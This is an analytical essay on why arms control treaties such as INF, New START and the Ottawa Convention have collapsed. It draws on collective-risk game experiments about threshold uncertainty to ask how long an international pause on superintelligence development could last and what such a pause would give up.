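The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Such missiles could hit European cities within minutes, leaving leaders almost no time to check whether a warning was real. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). Both could still put missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, which reduced what they gave up.

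Russia built a cruise missile, the 9M729, that the INF Treaty banned. When the United States left the treaty in August 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed Russia alone. In *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), he stated that Washington had complained since 2013 and that Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to break the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) describes a last meeting in January 2019, at which Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile. American officials refused because inspecting it would not show how far it could fly.

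Once Russia cheated, the United States gave up more through restraint and gained less from it. The missiles the treaty was meant to abolish were back in service, and the United States could not remove that danger by continuing to comply.

President Trump's other reason was China, which had never joined and had deployed thousands of land-based missiles in the banned range. Analysts disagreed about how much the United States was giving up by staying in the treaty. Some thought it could answer China with missiles on ships and aircraft, especially as it had few places in Asia to put land-based ones. Others replied that ships and aircraft were more expensive and easier to destroy. The German and Japanese governments, whose countries were within reach of such missiles, regretted the withdrawal, but they were not parties to the treaty and could not save it.

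Restraint ended in stages. In *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, Liang (2025) recounts that Putin promised in 2019 not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed one such missile, the 9M729. Russia dropped the promise in August 2025, citing American launchers sent to the Philippines and Australia for exercises. By then it had started mass production of another, the Oreshnik.

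The US Army had designed a missile with a range of 499 kilometres, one kilometre short of the ban, and tested it beyond that distance in 2021. A country that stays just inside a limit gives up less by obeying and needs less time to exceed it. Other weapons would have taken longer. In 2019 the Pentagon expected that deploying a land-based cruise missile would take about 18 months after a first test, and a ballistic one at least five years.

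### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Both gave up the option of loading more warheads onto missiles they already had. Without such limits, each might assume the worst about the other and plan for it. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges but said it would respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026.

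Putin had proposed that both countries keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump refused, calling the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" (DW, 2026). He wanted a better one that included China, according to Arab News' *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026). Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, welcomed the idea of a better treaty, but in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) she still favoured keeping the old limits for a year.

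Little has come of the plan for a better treaty:

- In February, the arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.
- In August, when those six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all. The headline of Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) means "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good".
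- In September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.
- In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and no limits. China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is far smaller than the other two.

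The United States came to see the limits as a greater disadvantage because they did not cover China's growing arsenal, but nothing here suggests that leaders had stopped fearing nuclear war. The Shenzhen declaration is a reason not to read much into shared statements of alarm, because in it three governments named the disaster they all wanted to avoid but accepted no limit on their weapons. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

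### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which can kill or maim a passer-by decades after a war. Unlike nuclear war, mines are not a mutual danger, since most victims live in poor countries with recent wars. European members joined largely to protect other people, and they gave up little when few of them expected an invasion.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that these are the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. They reduced the membership from 166 to 161. The governments gave their reasons in notices that the United Nations published in 2025 as *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland*.

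All five states said that their security had deteriorated, and all but Finland named Russia. Latvia, which had finished destroying its mines in 2010, now thought they added something to its defences that "cannot be replaced by alternative solutions". Lithuania wanted mines to slow an invading army and wear down its morale. Poland feared that an enemy would "exploit the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Estonia, more tentatively, wrote of an assumption that mines could do much to delay an invader. None argued that mines had become harmless, and most promised to keep protecting civilians.

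Governments facing the same enemy can value the same weapon differently, so even a frightening neighbour does not make withdrawal inevitable. Norway borders Russia, as Finland does, but its government stayed in the convention and regretted Finland's decision to leave.

Lithuania had already withdrawn in March 2025 from the treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (2025) called the decision unprecedented. Lithuania had never owned such weapons and had joined early to set an example to its neighbours. In the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), it said that its example had not worked and that Russia was using cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. It also claimed that newer versions, which destroy themselves if they fail to explode, are less dangerous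 to civilians. Like Bush in 2001, Lithuania argued that the danger had shrunk and that the weapon had become more useful.

Ukraine tried to suspend the landmine treaty in July 2025, although the treaty does not allow suspension, or withdrawal during a war. The other members rejected the suspension. A legal bar on leaving may therefore do little to restrain a country that thinks it is fighting for survival.

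### Four ways the balance shifts

**A rival becoming more threatening** is the clearest influence on the exits from the INF, New START and Ottawa treaties. The rival doesn't have to belong to the agreement. China had not signed INF or New START, but its missiles and warheads made both treaties less attractive to Washington.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested several explanations of withdrawal in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), using data on 493 international organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, and when other states had left. Nationalism was not the main driver. The Ottawa exits fit both findings, since the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving and Finland's prime minister followed within weeks. But most of these organisations did not ask members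 to give up weapons, so the study is only indirect evidence about arms control.

**New technology can increase what a state gains by leaving.** Missile interceptors improved after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was signed in 1972, and self-destructing cluster munitions made it easier for Lithuania to defend its decision to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. States usually faced a new enemy at the same time, so the separate effect of technology is hard to measure.

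**People forget the danger.** The best measurements of this forgetting come from outside arms control. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) found that after a flood, the number of flood insurance policies in affected American communities rose by about 9%, then drifted back to its old level in about a decade, although the risk of another flood remained. Governments have archives and planning staffs, so they may forget more slowly than homeowners, but Bush's description of mutual deterrence as a "grim theory" from a vanished world suggests that they forget too.

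**A treaty that prevents a disaster also prevents the events that would remind people why they signed it.** By 2019 Europeans had lived for three decades without American or Soviet missiles of the range banned by the INF Treaty on their soil. It is plausible that fear fades in such conditions and that states then leave, but the exits offer little direct support for this. Germany still valued the INF Treaty after all that time, and the states leaving the Ottawa Convention continued to praise its aims. However, a government is unlikely to admit that it has stopped caring about civilians, so official reasons probably understate how far fear had faded.

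### How long can a regime survive?

If an agreement has the same chance *r* of collapsing every year, the probability that it survives *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, so even a small yearly risk makes collapse likely over enough years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |

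The historical rate at which agreements have failed depends on which ones are counted. The ABM Treaty was in force for about 30 years, the INF Treaty for 31 and New START for 15. Three endings in 76 combined years come to about 4% a year, but this sample contains only failures. Adding five treaties that still exist (the Montreal Protocol, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Partial Test Ban, the biological weapons ban and the Outer Space Treaty) lowers the rate to about 0.9%. That is too low, because the biological weapons ban is counted as a survivor even though the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale. Eight hand-picked treaties are enough to show only that a yearly risk of a few per cent is not unusual.

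Assuming a constant rate of collapse is also a simplification. Collapses come in clusters, as when one invasion led five countries to leave the same treaty within three months. The rate also changes as an agreement ages. Members of the ozone treaty had less reason to leave over time because they found substitutes for the chemicals they gave up.

Whether an agreement's risk of collapse rises or falls over time can matter more than how high the risk is at the start. Suppose one agreement has a 10% risk of collapse in its first year, and the risk falls by a fifth every year. It has a 60% chance of lasting 20 years. Another starts with a risk of only 2%, but the risk grows by one percentage point every year. It has an 8% chance of lasting 20 years.

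### What would wear down an AI agreement?

An agreement to halt the development of superintelligence might well belong to the second kind, mainly because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a forbidden system that would cost $1 billion to train when the agreement began would cost $167 million a year later and under $5 million after three years. A limit on computing power would have to fall at the same pace to keep prohibiting the same systems.

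More states and companies could then afford to cheat, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller facilities, which are easier to hide. Each member would therefore be less sure that the others were complying. This is why Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades.

The sixfold figure is probably too high for a world with a moratorium. Researchers find many improvements by running experiments on large numbers of chips, which an agreement could restrict. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also found that much of the past gain depends on scale and that small models have improved far more slowly. A hold-out with few chips would therefore benefit less than the average suggests. But even a twofold gain each year would cut the computing power a defector needs by a factor of about a thousand in a decade. To stop that decline entirely,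 governments would need to restrict research as well as hardware, and satellites cannot detect new ideas.

Progress in safety would reduce the fear that sustains a pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals who could sustain a pause at a perceived risk of 15% may both prefer to race once safety research persuades them that the risk is only 5%. If they are right, ending the pause is not a failure, since a moratorium is supposed to end once its conditions are met. But the pause could end too early if confidence grows faster than safety. A method that controls today's systems may fail on a much more capable one, and a government that wants to resume development has a strong incentive to accept weak evidence that it is safe.

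Success might also weaken support for a moratorium more than for other agreements. Scientists could still measure the ozone layer after the ban on CFCs, but they could not measure how dangerous a superintelligence would have been if nobody built one. A quiet decade would look the same whether the moratorium had prevented a catastrophe or the danger had never existed. Experiments on weaker systems could provide some evidence, though sceptics could reply that these are different machines. If a warning incident had prompted the agreement, people might forget the incident over time.

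If the United States and China agreed to stop AI development while a third country continued, both would face the problem that China posed for the INF Treaty as a country outside it. They could also resume quickly. The United States had no banned missiles ready when it withdrew from the INF Treaty, but countries that paused AI development would presumably keep their data centres running for permitted uses, and could use them for a forbidden training run without building anything new. The ABM, INF and Ottawa treaties all required six months' notice of withdrawal. With missiles, that gave the other side time to respond before much had changed, but AI can advance considerably in six months.

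## Does cooperation survive when the danger is uncertain?

Treaties usually end for several reasons at once, so history rarely shows how much of a country's restraint came from fear. In a laboratory, researchers can change the danger and keep everything else the same. Economists and psychologists have done this with games in which group members must each give up money to prevent a loss to the whole group. They designed most of these games to resemble climate talks, but *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) includes the spread of technologies such as AI among the problems with the same structure.

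### Paying to avoid a probable loss

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known early version, in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*. Students played in groups of six and started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

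| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each player's money if everyone pays half | Each player's expected money if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Self-interest predicts most of this pattern. At 10% risk, the players did better to keep their money. At 50%, they had nothing to gain on average by paying. At 90%, paying was clearly worthwhile, but only if the others paid too, so the players had to trust each other. Half of the groups at 90% still failed, most of them narrowly.

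Those failures probably came more from poor coordination than from a lack of fear, because the players could not communicate. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar game in which players could propose a target for the group. If a group raised less than €120, every player lost 90% of their remaining money for certain, which is the same average loss as a 90% chance of losing everything. All ten groups reached €120.

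### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

In both games, the players knew how much they had to pay to be safe. Governments facing a real danger may not know how bad the disaster would be (impact uncertainty) or how far they can go before triggering it (threshold uncertainty). *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the two separately.

In the experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that they could not spend. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, the players each proposed a group total and pledged a number of chips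 themselves, but neither was binding. Each group played once for real money.

In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. With impact uncertainty, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. With threshold uncertainty, the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. In both cases every value in the range was equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked one after the players had bought their chips. A fourth version had both kinds of uncertainty.

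| Version | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average bought by the group | Players who bought fewer than they pledged | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 2% | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 2% | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 82% | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 75% | 0 of 10 |

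Cooperation did not suffer when players were unsure how large the loss would be. In the basic version, two groups failed, each because one player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, only four of the twenty groups bought enough chips to have any chance of safety, and the best of them had a 20% chance.

### Why the threshold matters more

Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 150 and each player buys 15 chips. A player who buys only the ten cheap chips saves €5, but the group then has 145 chips and everyone loses €15. That player finishes with €22.25 instead of €32.50. Nobody gains by cutting back alone, so the players only need to trust one another.

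Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not change a player's decision. A player who buys nothing saves €6 and gives up €0.75 in shared benefits, so any expected loss above €5.25 is enough to deter that choice. The expected loss is still €15, and even the smallest possible loss is €10.

With an uncertain threshold, the group is certain to be safe only if it buys all 200 chips. If it does, each player finishes with €30, compared with €16 if nobody buys any. But a player who leaves out their ten expensive chips saves €10, and the group still has 190 chips and a 90% chance of safety. The extra danger costs that player €1.50 on average, and the lost benefits cost another €0.50, so the player gains €8. The other nine players lose €2 each. Every player has the same incentive to cut back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

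Cooperation can unravel further. If all ten players buy only their cheap chips, the group has 100 chips and disaster is certain. Each cheap chip then costs its buyer €0.10 and returns €0.05, so a selfish player would buy none. In the experiment, 36% of players bought exactly ten chips and 30% bought none.

A simple condition from Fernández Domingos and colleagues' model captures the difference. If a disaster would take everything a player has, contributing pays when

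*r* × *P* > *c*

where *r* is the chance of loss if the group fails, *P* the chance that the player's own contribution decides whether it fails, and *c* the cost of contributing as a share of the player's money. When everyone knows the threshold and the group is aiming exactly at it, each contribution is decisive and *P* is 1. When the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, *P* is small, and a player can be very afraid of the disaster and still see little point in paying.

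When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed more for the group and pledged slightly more themselves than when it was known, but they bought about half as many chips. In a questionnaire, 66% of them said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. When the threshold was known, 71% said they had wanted to show what they really intended or to build trust. An ambitious joint target is therefore poor evidence that the parties mean to meet it, at least when each could fall short without obviously causing the disaster.

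### How narrow must the uncertainty be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much threshold uncertainty cooperation can survive. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 divided by the width of the range. Buying the last expensive chip is therefore worthwhile for a selfish player only if

width of the range ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*)

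where *X* is the loss from disaster, *c* the price of an expensive chip and *b* the benefit each player gets from it. With a loss of €15, this comes to 15/(1 − 0.05), or 15.8 chips. They then compared ranges on either side of that line.

| Possible thresholds | Value of the last expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
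| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down almost exactly where the formula predicted, once the chip was worth less to its buyer than the €1 it cost. When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. When the range was 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss.

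Scientists do not always have to locate a danger to within a few per cent, because the range of uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss. By the same formula, a loss of €95 would have been enough to sustain cooperation over the whole range from 100 to 200. The students could not have lost that much, because they had only €31 each, but a government that expects a catastrophe might easily think the stakes are that high compared with the gains it would give up through restraint. Dannenberg and colleagues cite the economist Michael McBride, who found that more uncertainty about a threshold can even increase contributions when the group stands to lose enough.

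The experiments show that when parties do not know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, their fear is spread over many small steps, and each party asks whether its own next step is dangerous enough to be worth giving up. They do not show that this uncertainty always outweighs the fear.

### Does a vague danger achieve anything?

People still contribute more when the threshold for disaster is uncertain than when there is no threshold. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups bought an average of 49 chips when there was no disaster to avoid and the chips brought only their small shared benefits. They bought 77 when there was a disaster with an uncertain threshold, and 151 when they knew the threshold. Purely selfish players would have bought nothing in either of the first two cases. The players evidently cared about the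 group as well, and the group had more to gain from cooperating when disaster threatened. Full cooperation was then worth €14 more per player than none, compared with only €4 more when there was no disaster to avoid.

Despite their extra effort, most groups suffered the disaster. They bought an average of 77 chips, and even the lowest possible threshold was 100. A quarter of the players bought some expensive chips, but only 2% bought all ten. Many said they bought cheap chips because the price was low. If people respond to AI risk in the same way, a vague fear would lead them to take the precautions that require little sacrifice but not the ones that require a lot.

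Partial effort is more useful when every contribution lowers the danger a little than when the group must reach a threshold. In Dannenberg and colleagues' repeated game, the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240. At €0 the group was safe without paying anything, and at €240 the players could save themselves only by giving up all their money. People disagree about AI in a similar way. Some think there is nothing to fear, and others think ordinary precautions would be useless.

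When players knew how likely each threshold was, two of ten groups paid in at least €120, the middle of the range of possible thresholds. The result was the same for both sets of odds the researchers tried. Groups did worse when they did not know the odds. In one version, a student in another room set the odds by placing 50 balls on a grid without being told what the balls were for, and none of the ten groups reached €120.

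First-round contributions mattered a great deal in these groups. The group that paid least contributed €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the group that paid most contributed €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Players who had no reliable guide to the danger followed one another's example. Groups whose members contributed equally also tended to pay more. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since it suggests that visible restraint by a few leading developers could influence others even before anyone knows how great the danger is.

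### Can a warning restore cooperation?

If uncertainty about the threshold undermines restraint, better information might restore it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 staff and students at an Australian university. They played in groups of six for ten rounds, and each player had $40. Some groups knew throughout that the threshold was $120. The others at first knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

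Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster on average, compared with 42% for groups that remained uncertain. The vaguer warning made no real difference (38%), while the more precise one raised the chance to 61%. Players clearly paid more after the precise warning, but each version had only ten groups, so the improvement from 42% to 61% could be random.

Even the precise warning did not make players cautious. A group could guarantee its safety by reaching $132, which meant paying $22 each. Most groups aimed for about $120, or $20 each, and accepted roughly an even chance of disaster to save $2 per player. Only two of the ten groups reached $132.

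Uncertainty did less damage here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where groups facing a wide range of possible thresholds had almost no chance of avoiding catastrophe. Hurlstone and colleagues note that their players could see what others contributed each round, not only what they promised. The range itself probably explains part of the difference. Because the threshold could be as low as $0, every dollar contributed reduced the risk of catastrophe, whereas the first 100 chips in the other game did not reduce it at all.

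A warning may also reveal that disaster is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell studied this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 adults recruited online and put in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, worth £20, and would lose 90% of what remained if the group failed to contribute enough. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was really between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

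These groups responded by paying much more in the second half of the game, but usually too late to reach the new target of 150 tokens. Only 28% of those with the vaguer warning and 36% of those with the precise one reached it, about the same as the 28% of groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the beginning. The precise warning did help groups reach the old target of 100 tokens, the middle of the original range. All of them reached it, compared with 80% of the groups that received no warning.

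The same experiment produced unusually direct evidence about forgone value. Every group reached the threshold when players knew it was 100 tokens, which required half their money, but only 64% did when players knew it was 150, which required three quarters. The danger was equally certain in both cases, and groups that fell short lost the same share of their remaining money. But reaching the lower threshold left each player with 20 tokens, while reaching the higher one left them with 10, compared with 4 if nobody paid. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that certainty may not be enough to secure cooperation when safety requires a larger sacrifice.

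Actual damage did not produce lasting effort either. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes an experiment by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti in which groups of six suffered losses in certain rounds if they had not yet paid enough. Many groups paid more just before those rounds and less afterward, and they were no more likely to reach the final target. About 40% of players contributed very little and relied on the others to make up the difference out of fear. Those who paid least often left with the most money. According to the article, similar proportions are likely in real life. Applying results from a game to governments is a large step, but a party known to be frightened risks having to cover what others don't contribute.

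A warning also has to be true, and checking it takes resources. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' model, players can buy information about the threshold, but they do so only when it costs much less than contributing. Sharing the information with the whole group lets cooperation begin at a lower level of risk. False information reduces success, especially when it comes from the best-connected members of a network. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also point out that people who benefit from confusion can deliberately prolong uncertainty, so research alone may not remove it. AI companies know more than anyone about their own systems but also profit from continuing, so outsiders have reason to want evidence from someone else.

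### How well do the games fit AI?

The players in most of these experiments all knew that a disaster was possible, but with AI even the existence of a threshold is in dispute. Under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, if the players thought there was only a 50% chance that any threshold existed, the expected loss would be €7.50 and the widest range that could support cooperation would shrink from 15.8 chips to 7.9. If they put the chance below 35%, the expected loss would be less than €5.25, and each would do better to buy nothing even if everyone knew exactly where the threshold would be. Doubt about whether the danger exists is therefore a kind of impact uncertainty, but one that can destroy cooperation, as it did in Milinski's 10% groups.

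This calculation assumes that all the players have the same doubts. If they do not, one sceptic may be enough to prevent restraint, as can happen in Roussel and colleagues' model when the two states hold different beliefs about the risk.

The games also add up everyone's contributions, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. Nobody can make up for a developer who builds an uncontrollable superintelligence. Barrett and Dannenberg's players kept their promises 98% of the time when they knew the threshold. Even if ten developers each independently kept a promise to hold back at that rate, the chance that all ten would keep it is only 82%.

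A developer who is well ahead cannot leave restraint to others, because its own system is the one that might cross the threshold. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it can stop the danger from growing by pausing, even while its rival races to catch up. Its decision matters far more than one chip among 200 did in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, so the temptation to free-ride, which ruined cooperation there, is weaker. The temptation returns when several developers are level, because one that pauses achieves little unless the others pause too.

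The companies in that model know how far safety research has advanced. A developer that does not know where the danger begins can run into it even without a rival. Suppose, with invented figures, that disaster will strike without warning at one of the next 100 steps in capability, each equally likely. The developer gains 1 point from each safe step and would lose 50 in a disaster. If it knew that step 70 was fatal, it would stop at 69. Since it does not know, it does best to plan on about 50 steps, because until then the expected gain from the next step exceeds the expected loss. That plan carries about a 50% chance of disaster. If the developer would lose 100 points in a disaster, it would not take even the first step. Here too, enough fear can make up for not knowing where the threshold is, but moderate fear allows a developer to approach it through steps that each look reasonable.

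Players in these games could lose at most a few tens of euros, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave their players an extra €20 so that nobody would finish out of pocket. People who fear for their lives might be more careful than these players, or might refuse to believe the warning. Most of the players were students, although the 750 adults in the later warning experiment ranged in age from 18 to 79 and also cooperated less when a demanding threshold was uncertain. None of the players had to answer to voters, shareholders or generals. The differences between versions of a game are therefore more informative than the success rates. Hurlstone and colleagues say that it is extremely hard to choose amounts of money that match the real climate problem, and nobody has tried to match them to AI.

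A larger difference is that the games offer no great prize for defecting. A player who contributed less in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could gain €8, but could not use the money to dominate the other nine. A government may expect superintelligence to let it dominate its rivals. Tan, who again assumes that the rival will continue, predicts that even "warning shots" (AI disasters short of extinction) will fail to slow the race because the winner would still take nearly everything. The experiments cannot test this prediction because no player had to fear what another would do with the winnings.

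## How much would AI restraint give up, and what risk would justify it?

In the laboratory games, a player who cheated could save a few euros. Companies and governments expect far more from advanced AI, including great wealth and perhaps military supremacy. The risk needed to justify restraint depends on the size of those gains and on whether a moratorium would cancel or only postpone them.

### What companies earn and spend

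Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was earning revenue at a rate of about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It had also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about eleven years' revenue at the October rate. The company warned in its filing that growth might slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Investors still valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

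Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that capital investment by nine American and Chinese companies will reach $957 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

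None of these figures measures what a moratorium would give up. Anthropic earns its revenue from existing models, and a moratorium on superintelligence would let it keep selling them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI company at full speed uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to develop stronger models and 5% for safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists the option of a pause during which all of that computing power would serve customers. Customers would have more than twice as much computing power at first, but would have to wait for better models.

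Shareholders would probably lose more than customers. Much of a $1.75 trillion valuation must rest on profits from models that don't exist yet. During a pause, competitors might catch up and force prices down, and Anthropic would still have to pay for its computing power.

### How much growth could AI bring?

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ widely. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that within ten years AI could profitably take over about 4.6% of the work in the American economy and make that work about 14% cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% over the whole decade, and Acemoglu expected national income to rise by about 1%. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Goldman Sachs, 2023) forecasts that AI will add 7% to world output over ten years.

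At the other extreme, Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, cites a 2021 forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson of a 30% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year. The Stanford economist Charles Jones falls in between. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), he assumes that AI might raise growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that Americans have averaged for 150 years.

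The table applies each figure to an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| Assumption about AI | Income after ten years, compared with today |
|---|---|
| No effect | 1.22 times |
| Acemoglu, about 1% added over the decade | 1.23 times |
| Goldman Sachs, 7% added over the decade | 1.30 times |
| Jones, 10% growth a year | 2.6 times |
| Davidson's explosive case, 30% growth a year | 13.8 times |

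The forecasts differ mainly because they assume different kinds of AI. Acemoglu counts savings on tasks that people already do. His estimate predates AI agents that can work alone for hours, so the share of tasks he counts is probably too low. Forecasts of explosive growth assume that AI will also do research. More machine researchers would produce more ideas and more wealth, which would pay for still more machine researchers. In Jones's calculation, 10% growth would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Slow experiments, physical work or regulation could limit this growth, and Jones notes that growth might slow at first while companies reorganise.

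A moratorium on superintelligence would therefore give up little if the cautious forecasts are right, because existing systems could deliver most of the gains those forecasts describe. It would give up a great deal if AI is about to take over research, but Jones points out that loss of control is also most likely in that case. A government that dismisses the danger because it expects AI to remain weak cannot consistently count on explosive growth.

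### Would the leader gain a decisive military advantage?

Some advocates of racing expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of everyone else. They reason that AI able to do most work would speed up industry and science, and that a country with far better technology would win any war. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival would be at stake. He also thought an international safety treaty "fanciful", according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The same year, a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

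In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner would gain so much. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which is decisive alone. A country only slightly behind could still defend itself, even if an army with today's AI might be helpless against one with very advanced AI. Better software also has to be built into drones and other weapons before it can win battles, and progress in robotics has been slow.

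A rival that has fallen behind can learn from the leader's published models or steal unpublished ones, since AI companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also agree with Katzke and Futerman that a desperate rival might attack the leader's data centres, and that very fast progress would make loss of control more likely. If humans lost control of AI, no country would have the advantage.

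Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of this is conclusive, and their doubts are weakest if AI progress accelerates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models progress from an AI that automates coding to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. In this scenario, a rival four months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished, which may be the kind of gap a decisive advantage requires.

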